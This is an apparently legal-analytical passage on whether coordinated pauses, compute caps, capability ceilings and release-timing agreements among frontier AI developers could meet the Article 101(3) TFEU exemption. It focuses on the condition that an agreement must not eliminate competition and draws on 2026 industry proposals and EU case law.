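# Coordinated AI Pauses and Compute Caps under EU Competition Law: The No-Elimination-of-Competition Condition

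## The exemption in EU competition law and why AI slowdowns need it

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the central rule in EU competition (antitrust) law on agreements between companies. Article 101(1) bans agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) exempts those that meet four conditions. The fourth is that the agreement must not let its parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question. Companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available (frontier developers) would probably need this exemption if they agreed with one another to pause training, cap computing power, limit what their models can do or delay releases.

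The issue became practical in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally hold safety talks. Within a week, four paying subscribers had sued the four companies in a federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). That case depends on American law, but EU law has its own ban on anticompetitive agreements and its own exemption from that ban.

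### What Article 101(1) bans

The EU treaty's ban on anticompetitive arrangements covers agreements between "undertakings" (anyone who carries on an economic activity), decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination. It applies if the arrangement may affect trade between member states and has the object or effect of restricting competition within the EU. The treaty's examples include price fixing and agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to stop training new models limits technical development in the plain sense of the words. So does a compute cap, an agreed ceiling on the computation used to train a model. A cap may also limit investment, since a developer bound by it has less reason to build large data centres.

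Article 101 can apply even if the companies sign nothing. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, a study of how EU competition law applies to cooperation between AI companies, explain that a gentlemen's agreement is enough, as is a partial or conditional deal struck during negotiations. A deal counts even if the parties never carry it out. Non-profit status gives no protection if private firms do or could carry on the same activity. For looser forms of coordination, the European Commission, the EU's executive and competition authority, asks whether contacts between companies have removed or substantially reduced their uncertainty about one another's conduct. It set out this test in its *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), the 2004 Guidelines for short. (Article 81 was the old number of Article 101.) A chief executive who names the month in which training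 will stop reduces that uncertainty much more than one who posts that a rival is right about slowing down.

The European Commission's list of parameters of competition includes price, output, product quality, product variety and innovation. If three bakeries in a small town agree not to introduce new products for a year, customers can still choose between them on price and quality, but the bakeries no longer compete to develop new breads. Article 101(1) can apply to that loss alone. AI developers likewise compete on subscription prices, the quality of their existing models and the development of the next model. A coordinated pause would mainly affect competition to develop the next model.

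### Restrictions by object

An agreement can be shown to restrict competition either by its likely effects on the market or by its object. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that nobody has to prove its effects. The European Commission puts price fixing, market sharing and output limitation between competitors in this class. Hua and Belfield add payments to a competitor to delay the launch of a rival product. An agreement on when finished models may go on sale is worryingly similar to such payments.

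Whether a safety pause is a restriction by object is debatable. The 2004 Guidelines base the presumption of harm on the seriousness of the restriction and on experience with similar ones, and nobody has much experience with agreements to pause AI training. The European Commission also considers an agreement's objective aims and context, so developers could point to the danger they were trying to avert. But the treaty expressly mentions technical development, and an agreement among leading rivals not to build better products looks much like an output limitation. Good intentions would not settle the matter, because an authority can find a restriction by object without proof that the parties meant to harm competition.

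Whether a pause is classified as a restriction by object determines how much an authority must prove, but probably not whether developers need the exemption. If the pause is not a restriction by object, the authority must show that negative effects on prices, output, innovation, quality or variety are reasonably probable and more than trivial. The European Commission expects such effects where the parties have some market power, which it defines to include the ability to hold innovation below the competitive level for a significant period. An agreement among most of the leading developers to hold back their next models would be hard to defend on that test, though a pact between two minor developers might pass.

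The case law offers a narrower alternative to the exemption. In *Wouters*, a 2002 judgment about the rules of the Dutch bar, the Court of Justice held that a professional rule fell outside Article 101(1) because it was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. Hua and Belfield mention this alternative but note that the rule had a public-law character. A private pact between AI companies lacks that character. The Court also held in its 2023 *European Superleague* judgment that this reasoning does not apply to restrictions by object. Most slowdown agreements would therefore have to rely on Article 101(3).

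### What happens to an unlawful agreement

Article 101(2) makes a prohibited agreement automatically void. If one developer under a prohibited pause agreement secretly resumes training, the others cannot ask a court to hold it to its promise. Only the offending clauses are void if the rest of the contract can stand without them, but in a pause agreement the offending clause is likely to be the pause itself.

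The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) governs enforcement and lets the Commission fine each participant up to 10% of its total turnover in the preceding business year, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. The amount depends on the gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission can also order the parties to end the agreement and, in urgent cases, impose interim measures before finishing its investigation. National competition authorities and courts apply Article 101 too. Customers may sue for damages, and Hua and Belfield warn that such claims can far exceed the original fine.

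### American companies, and slowdowns that need no exemption

Many of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, but EU law can still reach them. According to Hua and Belfield, it can apply to any foreign company that has activities or customers in the EU, or whose conduct otherwise affects EU trade. Suppose four companies agree in San Francisco to withhold their next models for a year. Users in Paris and Warsaw get those models a year late, so the agreement takes effect in the EU even though it was signed in America and all the data centres are there. According to legalblog.ie's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101(3) TFEU*, a set of summaries of Commission guidance, if an agreement as a whole can affect trade between member states, EU law covers all of it, including clauses that would have no such effect by themselves. A waiver from Washington would remove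 liability under American law but not under Article 101.

A developer that slows down independently makes no agreement, so Article 101 does not apply, although the rules on abuse of a dominant position still do. A slowdown required by law is not an agreement between competitors either, because the companies have no choice left to coordinate. But if officials merely allow rivals to talk, as Amodei proposed, anything the rivals then agree is still their own agreement.

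The Californian plaintiffs make a similar distinction. Huamani reports that they object to companies slowing down by agreement, but not to companies slowing down individually for the sake of safety. Developers reply, in effect, that competition prevents individual restraint. In July 2026, senior employees of several labs signed a statement that described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and called on the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. This argument needs careful wording in Europe, because the European Commission rejects any claim that a restrictive agreement is justified by securing fair conditions of competition, a task it leaves to legislators. Developers would therefore have a poor defence if they argued that they should stop together out of fairness to each company. The argument has a chance if their point is that competition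 keeps every company from doing adequate safety work, provided they can fit it into the four conditions.

### The four conditions

Article 101(3) requires all of the following:

1. **Efficiency gains.** The agreement must improve the production or distribution of goods or services, or promote technical or economic progress.
2. **A fair share for consumers.** Users of the products concerned must receive enough of the benefit to make up for what the restriction costs them.
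3. **Indispensability.** Every restriction must be necessary to achieve the gains, so a milder workable alternative rules out a harsher one.
4. **No elimination of competition.** The agreement must not give the parties the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

Any type of agreement can qualify for the exemption in principle, even one that restricts competition by object, though the European Commission considers severe restrictions unlikely to qualify.

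Safety is not itself one of the four conditions, and goals from elsewhere in the treaties count only to the extent that they fit within one of them. The benefits must also normally reach users in the same market where competition is restricted. Hua and Belfield accept that safety improvements can count as such benefits, and one of the European Commission's examples supports them. In it, two tyre makers cooperate, bring a substantially safer tyre to market three years early and gain enough market power to raise prices by 5%. The benefit of the safer tyre probably outweighs the price rise. A pause is harder to justify because users wait longer for a new product. The developers would have to show either that the eventual model is safer by enough to be worth the wait, or that users are better off without the model that would otherwise have come sooner.

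Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, whoever alleges an infringement must prove that the agreement restricts competition, and developers claiming the exemption must then prove that they meet its conditions. Hua and Belfield quote the Court of Justice as asking for "convincing arguments and evidence". For efficiency gains, developers must show what the benefit is, how the agreement produces it, how large and likely it is, and when it will arrive. Much of the evidence about AI risk consists of forecasts on which experts differ widely, and developers will not get the exemption if the evidence leaves real doubt.

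Developers must also judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies for the exemption. Until 2004 companies could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an individual exemption. The Council of the European Union abolished that system by regulation, and since 1 May 2004 an agreement has been lawful or unlawful from the start, depending on whether it meets the conditions. Companies and their lawyers act on their own assessment and find out later whether an authority or a court agrees. Constantin concludes that Europe has no waiver to grant. That is true of individual exemptions, but the regulation allows the Commission to declare, on its own initiative, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement where the EU's public interest requires it. National courts and authorities may not then rule otherwise. Developers can lobby for such a decision, but they have no right to one.

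The Commission is working on a reform of these procedures. It consulted the public between July and October 2025, according to its page on the *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states to follow in 2027 at the earliest. Developers who want to act sooner have to rely on the present rules and any signals from enforcers. In September 2026, a Law360 article gave the view of Europe's top antitrust enforcer in its headline, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. According to the same article, a senior American official wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. A headline is weak evidence of policy, but an authority that believes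 competition between AI companies reduces risk will not readily accept that removing that competition would make AI safer.

### Why the fourth condition can decide a case alone

The four conditions are cumulative, so an agreement must meet all of them to be exempt. An authority can examine them in any order and stop once it finds one that is not met. It could therefore rule against a coordinated pause on the fourth condition alone, without deciding how dangerous advanced AI is.

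The fourth condition also works differently from the second. In deciding whether consumers get a fair share of the benefits, the European Commission uses a sliding scale: the more an agreement restricts competition, the larger the benefits must be, and large enough benefits can justify a serious restriction. Under the fourth condition, no benefit can justify eliminating competition, because the 2004 Guidelines give the protection of rivalry priority over any efficiency gains. A two-year pause that eliminated competition for a substantial part of the products would be void, and the developers could be fined, even if they proved that it would greatly reduce the chance of a catastrophe, that users would benefit and that no milder measure would do. The case law determines how much rivalry must disappear before competition counts as eliminated.

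The European Commission defends this priority on economic grounds. It argues that rivalry drives efficiency and innovation, so the short-term gains from an agreement that ends rivalry will be smaller than the long-term losses, which include higher prices, less innovation and money wasted defending an entrenched position. This reasoning fits a safety pause badly, because supporters of a pause expect the loss of rivalry to be temporary and the benefit, if a disaster is averted, to be permanent. That is a fair criticism of the rule, and because the 2004 Guidelines do not bind the courts, a court might consider it when deciding how much competition has to survive. But the treaty makes the fourth condition a separate requirement, with no exception for unusually large benefits. Developers who want the exemption therefore have to show that real competition would continue during the slowdown, even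 if they have a strong case that safety is worth losing it.

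## Four kinds of slowdown agreement and what each one restricts

How much competition remains during a slowdown depends on which activity the developers agree to limit. A developer first trains a new model on huge amounts of text and other data (pretraining), then trains it further to shape its behaviour (fine-tuning), tests it and releases it to users. A coordinated pause stops the training. A compute cap limits how much computation the training can use, a capability ceiling limits what the finished model can do, and a release-timing agreement limits only when users get it.

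### Coordinated pauses

Under a coordinated pause, developers stop training or developing certain models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. They stop competing to build the next model, which removes most of their competition in innovation. They can still sell their existing models, cut prices, sign up customers and build new applications.

The wording of a pause agreement determines how much developers can still compete. If it bars only new pretraining runs, each developer can go on fine-tuning its existing models and connecting them to new tools, so quality keeps improving. If it bars all further development, quality stops improving too. A pause does not restrict prices directly, but a developer that no longer fears a rival's better model has less reason to offer discounts.

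The simplest design is a pause of fixed length that applies to every lab. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all labs to pause training for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that the letter attracted tens of thousands of signatories, but that no lab paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

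A pause can also depend on test results. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
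3. Other developers receive notice of the failure. They too stop developing and deploying similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose company A finds that its new model gives detailed help with making a pathogen. Company A must stop, and so must company B, which has a similar model in training. Company C, which builds models that only forecast the weather, can carry on. Competition continues normally until a model shows a dangerous ability, and then stops only for similar models. But the leading general-purpose models have much the same abilities, so "similar" could easily cover all of them.

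The scheme also restricts more than a halt to training would. Because it covers deployment, it could keep products off the market, which would reduce variety and perhaps push up prices. The limit on publishing deprives outsiders of research they might have built on. If company A was ahead when its model failed, company B cannot catch up while A fixes it.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what obliges a developer to stop:

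- **Voluntary pausing.** No developer promises anything, but each faces public pressure to pause.
- **A pausing agreement.** Developers sign a contract with one another. They commission a third party to run the tests, notify the other parties of any failure and pause until the model is safe enough.
- **A mutual auditor.** Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests all its frontier models. When one client's model fails, the auditor informs the other clients and they pause too.
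- **A legal requirement.** Legislation or regulation obliges developers to pause.

Felstead, who writes about American law, sees little antitrust risk in the voluntary version and considerable risk in the contract. He considers the auditor version somewhat easier to defend, because an independent body applies objective tests, and sees no violation in obeying a legal requirement. The voluntary version is riskier in the EU than this ranking suggests, because developers who tell one another directly about failed tests and planned pauses could be engaging in a concerted practice. Felstead points out in his later article that the commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defectors that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists.

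In an unusual variant of a pause, OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead observes that OpenAI could stop competing by its own decision, but that assistance presumably needs the other company's consent, which would turn the arrangement into an agreement. This would affect competition more drastically than a pause, because the same companies resume competing when a pause ends, whereas under this clause one competitor would have joined another.

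### Compute caps

A compute cap would limit the size of each party's training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. The parties could still compete to get more out of the same number of operations through better algorithms and data, and they would set their own prices and release dates.

Effective compute is the physical computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency with which training uses it. Suppose a cap holds every training run at its present size while training efficiency triples each year. After one year, a capped run achieves what would have taken three times the computation at the start. If developers would also have quadrupled the physical size of their runs each year without the cap, their effective compute would have grown 12-fold (3 × 4) in the first year.

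| Years after the cap begins | Effective compute with the cap | Effective compute without it | Capped as a share of uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 | 144 | 6% |
| 3 | 27 | 1,728 | 1.6% |

So developers under the cap still benefit from being more inventive than their rivals, and one that improves its efficiency fivefold in a year will beat one that only doubles it. The cap also deprives users of a great deal of progress, and the loss grows every year.

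A threefold yearly gain is close to the historical estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The margin of error, five to 14 months, gives a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The present rate may well be higher, since the estimate covers a period before AI did much of the research itself. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.

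How much a compute cap restricts innovation depends on what it covers as well as how high it is. Researchers find more efficient methods partly by running experiments, which also need computation. A cap on each training run does not limit those experiments, but a cap on a developer's total computation would ration them and so restrict innovation far more. Neither cap has to limit the computation a model uses to answer a user's question, which is another way to improve results.

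Supporters of a slowdown are drawn to limits on computation because it is scarce and hard to replace. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that efforts to restrain frontier AI have significant leverage because it depends on large amounts of computation from a very specific supply chain. Anthropic has named chip fabrication, power grid expansion and the bandwidth between chips as factors that could limit progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. A cap on computation is also a serious restriction, because developers have only partial substitutes for it.

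The EU's AI Act provides a reference point for the size of a cap. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion useful operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach that total. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold or classify other models as posing systemic risk.

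Crossing the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates duties for developers but does not prohibit anything. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, lists the main duties, which have applied since August 2025. Developers must test their models against adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from intruders and report serious incidents. Developers who wanted a cap could also measure it in FLOP, but they could hardly use the same limit. By outside estimates, the largest models passed 10^25 FLOP in about 2023, so a cap at that level would require new models to use less training compute than some that developers already sell. A fixed cap would also permit more capable models as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as 9 × 10^25 FLOP did in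 2024, when the Act became law.

### Capability ceilings

Under a capability ceiling, developers agree not to build models that exceed a defined level of ability. They may use any amount of computation and any training method. They can also compete to make models below the ceiling cheaper, faster and more reliable.

A narrow ceiling might cover only a model's ability to help design a biological weapon. Few customers want that, so almost all competition would continue. A ceiling on hacking ability would restrict competition more, because the skill a model uses to find and exploit software flaws also helps customers find and repair them. A general ceiling, such as a maximum length of task that a model can complete without help, would limit the quality of every leading product. Developers below the ceiling would still compete to reach it. Once several had reached it, they would have to compete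 on price, speed and service, and a customer who wanted a more capable model could not buy one from any of them.

A capability ceiling is also harder to obey than a compute cap. A developer can calculate how many operations a training run will use before starting it, but often learns what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. A cautious developer would therefore aim well below the agreed level, so in practice the agreement would restrict development more than its text requires.

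### Release-timing agreements

A release-timing agreement restricts only when developers may offer finished models to users, not their research or training. It directly reduces the quality and variety of products on the market. Prices may also be higher, because new models put downward pressure on the prices of old ones.

The effect on competition depends on whether the agreement sets a waiting period or a common release date. Suppose company A finishes a model in March and company B in June. If both must test for two months before release, A launches in May and B in August, so A keeps the reward for being first. If both must wait until September, A loses its three-month lead and much of its reason to finish early. The common date therefore weakens competition in innovation even though it doesn't limit research.

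An agreement that delays only the release of new models also does little about the danger that most worries its likely supporters, which is that AI companies use their newest models to build the next ones. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems and that its engineers shipped around eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. This internal work would continue at full speed during the delay. Developers would therefore find it hard to argue that the delay was necessary to slow AI research, though they might justify it as time for safety testing.

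### What developers and their employees proposed in 2026

Proposals made in 2026 range from an agreed pause to limits imposed by law. In June, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help build better AI models. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead reports that, in Anthropic's view, a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. The labs would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. According to Scientific American, Anthropic offered arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

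This was a conditional expectation and did not commit Anthropic to anything. But it came closer than the year's other proposals to the kind of agreement that Article 101 covers, because an offer to stop if others stop would become an agreement once a rival accepted it. Acceptance was a long way off. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that the necessary means of verification, agreed thresholds and responsible body did not exist. Anthropic planned to start by convening talks with policymakers, researchers, civil-society groups and other AI companies.

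More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July statement "Pacing the Frontier". The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, summarises its three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, this automation would pose serious risks, and building the option to "pace" it is a good way to address them. The signatories addressed the US government, so they were not proposing a private pact between their employers.

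In his September essay, Amodei set out a three-step plan. He immediately committed Anthropic to only one step, giving outside evaluators ongoing access to the company much like that of employees. He also asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and asked democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support. Constantin reports that, as an alternative to the antitrust waiver, Washington could mediate the companies' safety talks itself.

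Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". That rules out a general pause, but a limit on the rate of progress could still take the form of a compute cap, a temporary capability ceiling or a compulsory testing period. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He also argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A competition authority might read that phrase as a wish to protect the leaders' positions, since competition consists of the risk of losing one's advantage.

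The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, moved from coordination between companies towards legislation. It called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give evaluators a place inside the company. The law would also govern the general pace of frontier development and set a speed limit, so that AI models do not build their own successors without human involvement. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially.

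Anthropic's own steps were smaller. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

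In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, so six waits would gain 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the waiting period proposed for the law would gain between 360 and 540 days. Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Developers might want an agreement for this reason if legislation fails, because a company that waits alone loses more as the wait gets longer.

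The waiting period does not fit neatly into any of the four types. It reverses a release-timing agreement, since customers can use the new model immediately while the developer's own capabilities researchers have to wait. If rivals agreed to it, they would slow competition in innovation but would not at first affect the quality and variety of released products. It would probably do less immediate harm in the European market than a delayed release, and it addresses the danger of self-improvement more directly.

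### The replies, the lawsuit and the enforcers

The other companies committed to very little in their public replies to the September essay. According to Constantin, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Neither reply, as reported, specified a compute limit, a capability level or a release date.

These replies matter for the Californian subscribers' lawsuit, filed on 18 September. Felstead explains that an agreement is the key element of such a case in American law, and that courts have not treated tacit coordination alone between a few large companies as a violation. The subscribers therefore need to show more than that several chief executives share an opinion. Euronews' *Las grandes tecnológicas se ponen de acuerdo y son demandadas por ello* ("Big tech companies agree and are sued for it", 2026) describes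 the companies as agreeing, but agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing on a course of action. Altman's promise to match Anthropic comes closest to a coordinated act, but it concerned outside evaluators, whose use does not in itself slow training.

Other critics focus on Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is winning the AI race. He notes that the company already follows the testing and auditing practices that Amodei wants governments to require of everybody. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Even a sincere proposal can favour Anthropic, because a smaller rival might have to delay a model to comply with a standard that Anthropic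 already meets.

Senior officials in Brussels emphasised different things. On 14 September Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's executive vice-president in charge of competition, warned of a high "level of concentration of economic power" and presented European regulation as a way to identify problems with AI quickly (laSexta, *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE*, 2026). She also insisted that the EU keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries (RTP, *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA*, 2026). Two days later, in her State of the Union address, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen supported slowing AI development and promised to convene AI labs to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier AI development (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs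 AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026).

The two positions are compatible if public authorities set the pace, but they conflict if the labs leave such a meeting with a private agreement, which Article 101 would still cover. Existing guidance offers little protection. Constantin notes that the Commission's only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

By late June, before the September essay, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a joint public inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead reports that several submissions asked for protection for safety cooperation between AI labs. He wants any new guidelines to specify when a court could weigh the benefits of a pause against its harms. American courts normally condemn agreements to limit output without weighing their benefits and harms.

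## When competition counts as eliminated

An agreement fails the fourth condition if it gives the parties "the possibility of eliminating competition" for "a substantial part of the products in question". The treaty does not define these phrases, so their meaning comes from the 2004 Guidelines and from judgments about cars, container shipping and football.

### The wording of the treaty

The word "possibility" means that an agreement can fail because of the power it gives the parties, even if they have not yet used that power. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023) concerned the rules of FIFA and UEFA, the governing bodies of world and European football. The rules required their prior approval for any new competition between clubs and allowed them to punish clubs and players who took part in an unapproved one.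 The Court found that these rules enabled the two bodies to prevent all competition, because no clear and objective criteria limited their discretion. By the same reasoning, a pause that the signatories can extend at will is legally riskier than its planned length suggests.

A speculative possibility that competition will be eliminated is not enough to fail the condition. In *Matra Hachette SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), a carmaker argued before the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) that a joint venture between two rivals might one day give them a dominant position. The court refused to overturn the exemption on that ground, partly because the carmaker had not shown that this was likely while the exemption lasted.

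Eliminating competition means more than restricting it, but EU courts do not require every competitor to disappear. In *European Superleague*, the Court of Justice referred to the elimination of "all effective competition", and the courts do not read that phrase literally. In 1992, a group of shipping lines that carried containers between northern Europe and the United States signed the Trans-Atlantic Agreement, under which they set freight rates together and agreed how much capacity each would offer. Other lines still carried roughly a quarter of the trade, but the Commission refused an exemption under the fourth condition. The Court of First Instance upheld the refusal in 2002 in *Atlantic Container Line*. The question was whether the remaining competitors could put real pressure on the members, and the court agreed with the Commission that they could not.

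No fixed percentage makes a part of the market "substantial". The members of the Trans-Atlantic Agreement held about 75% of their market in 1992 and between 65% and 70% in 1993, which was clearly enough. The court added that a group of shipping lines with 50% would not automatically fail the condition. That remark concerned liner conferences, a traditional form of cooperation that EU law then exempted as a category, so AI developers with a similar share can rely on it only to a limited extent.

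The "products in question" are those in the relevant market, which includes whatever customers treat as real substitutes. Companies often try to widen the market so that their share looks smaller. When the shipping lines went back to court over a successor agreement, they argued that Mediterranean ports competed with those of northern Europe. The court excluded the Mediterranean ports in its 2003 judgment, noting that the companies' examples showed customers moving at most 7,900 standard containers there over three years. The members had carried more than 1.4 million on the northern route in 1996 alone. AI developers might likewise want to count every chatbot as a competitor of their best models. They would need evidence that customers switch between them, and if few do, a handful of signatories could hold nearly the whole market.

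### How the Commission assesses the condition

The European Commission's method, set out in paragraphs 105 to 116 of the 2004 Guidelines, starts with how much competition existed before the agreement and how much the agreement removes. When competition is already weak, a smaller further loss can eliminate it. An agreement between two bakeries not to compete leaves customers plenty of choice in a large city but none in a village with no other bakery. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a slowdown agreement could fail the condition by removing less competition than it would take in a crowded industry.

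Market shares are relevant but not decisive. The Commission also examines whether competitors have the capacity and incentive to win customers from the parties. A competitor that is short of capacity or has higher costs can do little to win those customers, whatever its market share. An agreement also harms competition more if the parties' products are close substitutes, or if it includes a "maverick", a company whose independent behaviour has kept the others competing. If a developer known for undercutting its rivals joined a pause, competition could suffer more than that developer's market share suggests.

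The parties' conduct after signing provides further evidence. If they raise prices by a large amount and keep them high, the Commission infers that they face no real competitive pressure. Withdrawing discounts during a pause might support the same inference about AI developers. However, companies have to judge whether their agreement is legal before they sign it, when this evidence is not yet available. Stable prices would also be weak evidence that competition in innovation had survived.

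New companies might enter the market and restore competition. The parties have to identify these potential entrants and explain why they exert real pressure, since a general claim that entry is easy is not enough. The Commission then considers:

- regulation;
- the cost of entry, especially money that an entrant could not recover if it left;
- the smallest scale at which a company can operate efficiently;
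- the quality of the entrants' technology;
- whether large customers would help a new supplier get started;
- how existing companies would respond;
- the industry's growth prospects and its record of past entry.

Rapid growth makes frontier AI attractive to newcomers, but entry is risky because a company cannot recover what it spent on training if nobody wants the model.

Three hypothetical cases at the end of the passage show how the factors combine. In each, the parties or the leading party holds about 70% of the market.

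| Agreement | Competition from others | Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A brewer with 70% of beer sales through cafés and similar outlets signs five-year exclusive contracts with outlets that account for 40% of sales. | Four small brewers have 5% or 10% each. They generally follow the leader's prices, and nobody has entered recently. | Competition is likely to be eliminated. |
| Four shipping firms with more than 70% of the market coordinate schedules and prices. Prices rise by 30% to 100%. | Four other firms remain, the largest with about 14%. They add no significant capacity, and nobody enters. | The parties can eliminate competition. |
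| An appliance maker with 65% and a rival with 5% form a joint venture to produce the rival's new, more efficient motor. | One competitor has 15%. A major international producer has just bought another, which gives it the local service network it needs to enter. | Competition is probably not eliminated. |

The European Commission says that these cases do not establish thresholds. But because the market shares in them are so similar, they show how much can depend on one strong competitor. The appliance makers' agreement meets the condition because the international producer has efficient technology of its own and could realistically enter the market. A slowdown agreement would need a comparably strong competitor outside it. The appliance makers' agreement also has the advantage of putting a better product on the market, which a pause would not do.

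### Innovation as a form of competition that must survive

Paragraph 110 is the most serious obstacle to a coordinated pause. In it, the European Commission says that an agreement fails the fourth condition if it "eliminates competition in one of its most important expressions". Its two examples are price competition and competition in innovation and the development of new products.

On this view, developers cannot make up for the loss of innovation competition by competing harder on price. Suppose the four companies that supply an entire market agree to develop no new models for two years, then compete so hard for customers that prices halve. Users benefit from the lower prices, but the agreement still fails the condition because none of the companies is competing to develop the next model.

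The passage leaves some room for milder agreements because it applies when an agreement eliminates competition in innovation, not when it only reduces it. Developers under a compute cap can still compete to find better algorithms, and strong developers outside the agreement may keep training during a pause. The Commission calls for a realistic analysis of all sources of competition, so an authority applying paragraph 110 should consider more than what the parties have stopped doing.

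The legal support for paragraph 110 is also weaker for innovation than for price. The Commission cites *Metro*, a 1977 Court of Justice judgment, in a footnote on price competition, but it cites no judgment for innovation. The Commission also wants the 2004 Guidelines applied "reasonably and flexibly", though it has said that it will follow them. Developers planning a complete pause can therefore expect the Commission to rely on paragraph 110. They would have to persuade a court, which the 2004 Guidelines do not bind, that the paragraph is too strict.

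The emphasis on innovation fits the Commission's priority on rivalry over efficiency gains. The Commission also argues that companies without effective competition have less incentive to maintain or build on the gains from an agreement. By the same reasoning, developers in a safety pause who no longer fear competition from one another might become complacent about safety research too, although supporters of a pause expect the opposite. The Commission's argument is stronger if customers reward safer products, since competition then gives developers a reason to make them, but weaker for catastrophic risks, which fall largely on people who are not the developer's customers.

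### Competition among the parties and from outside

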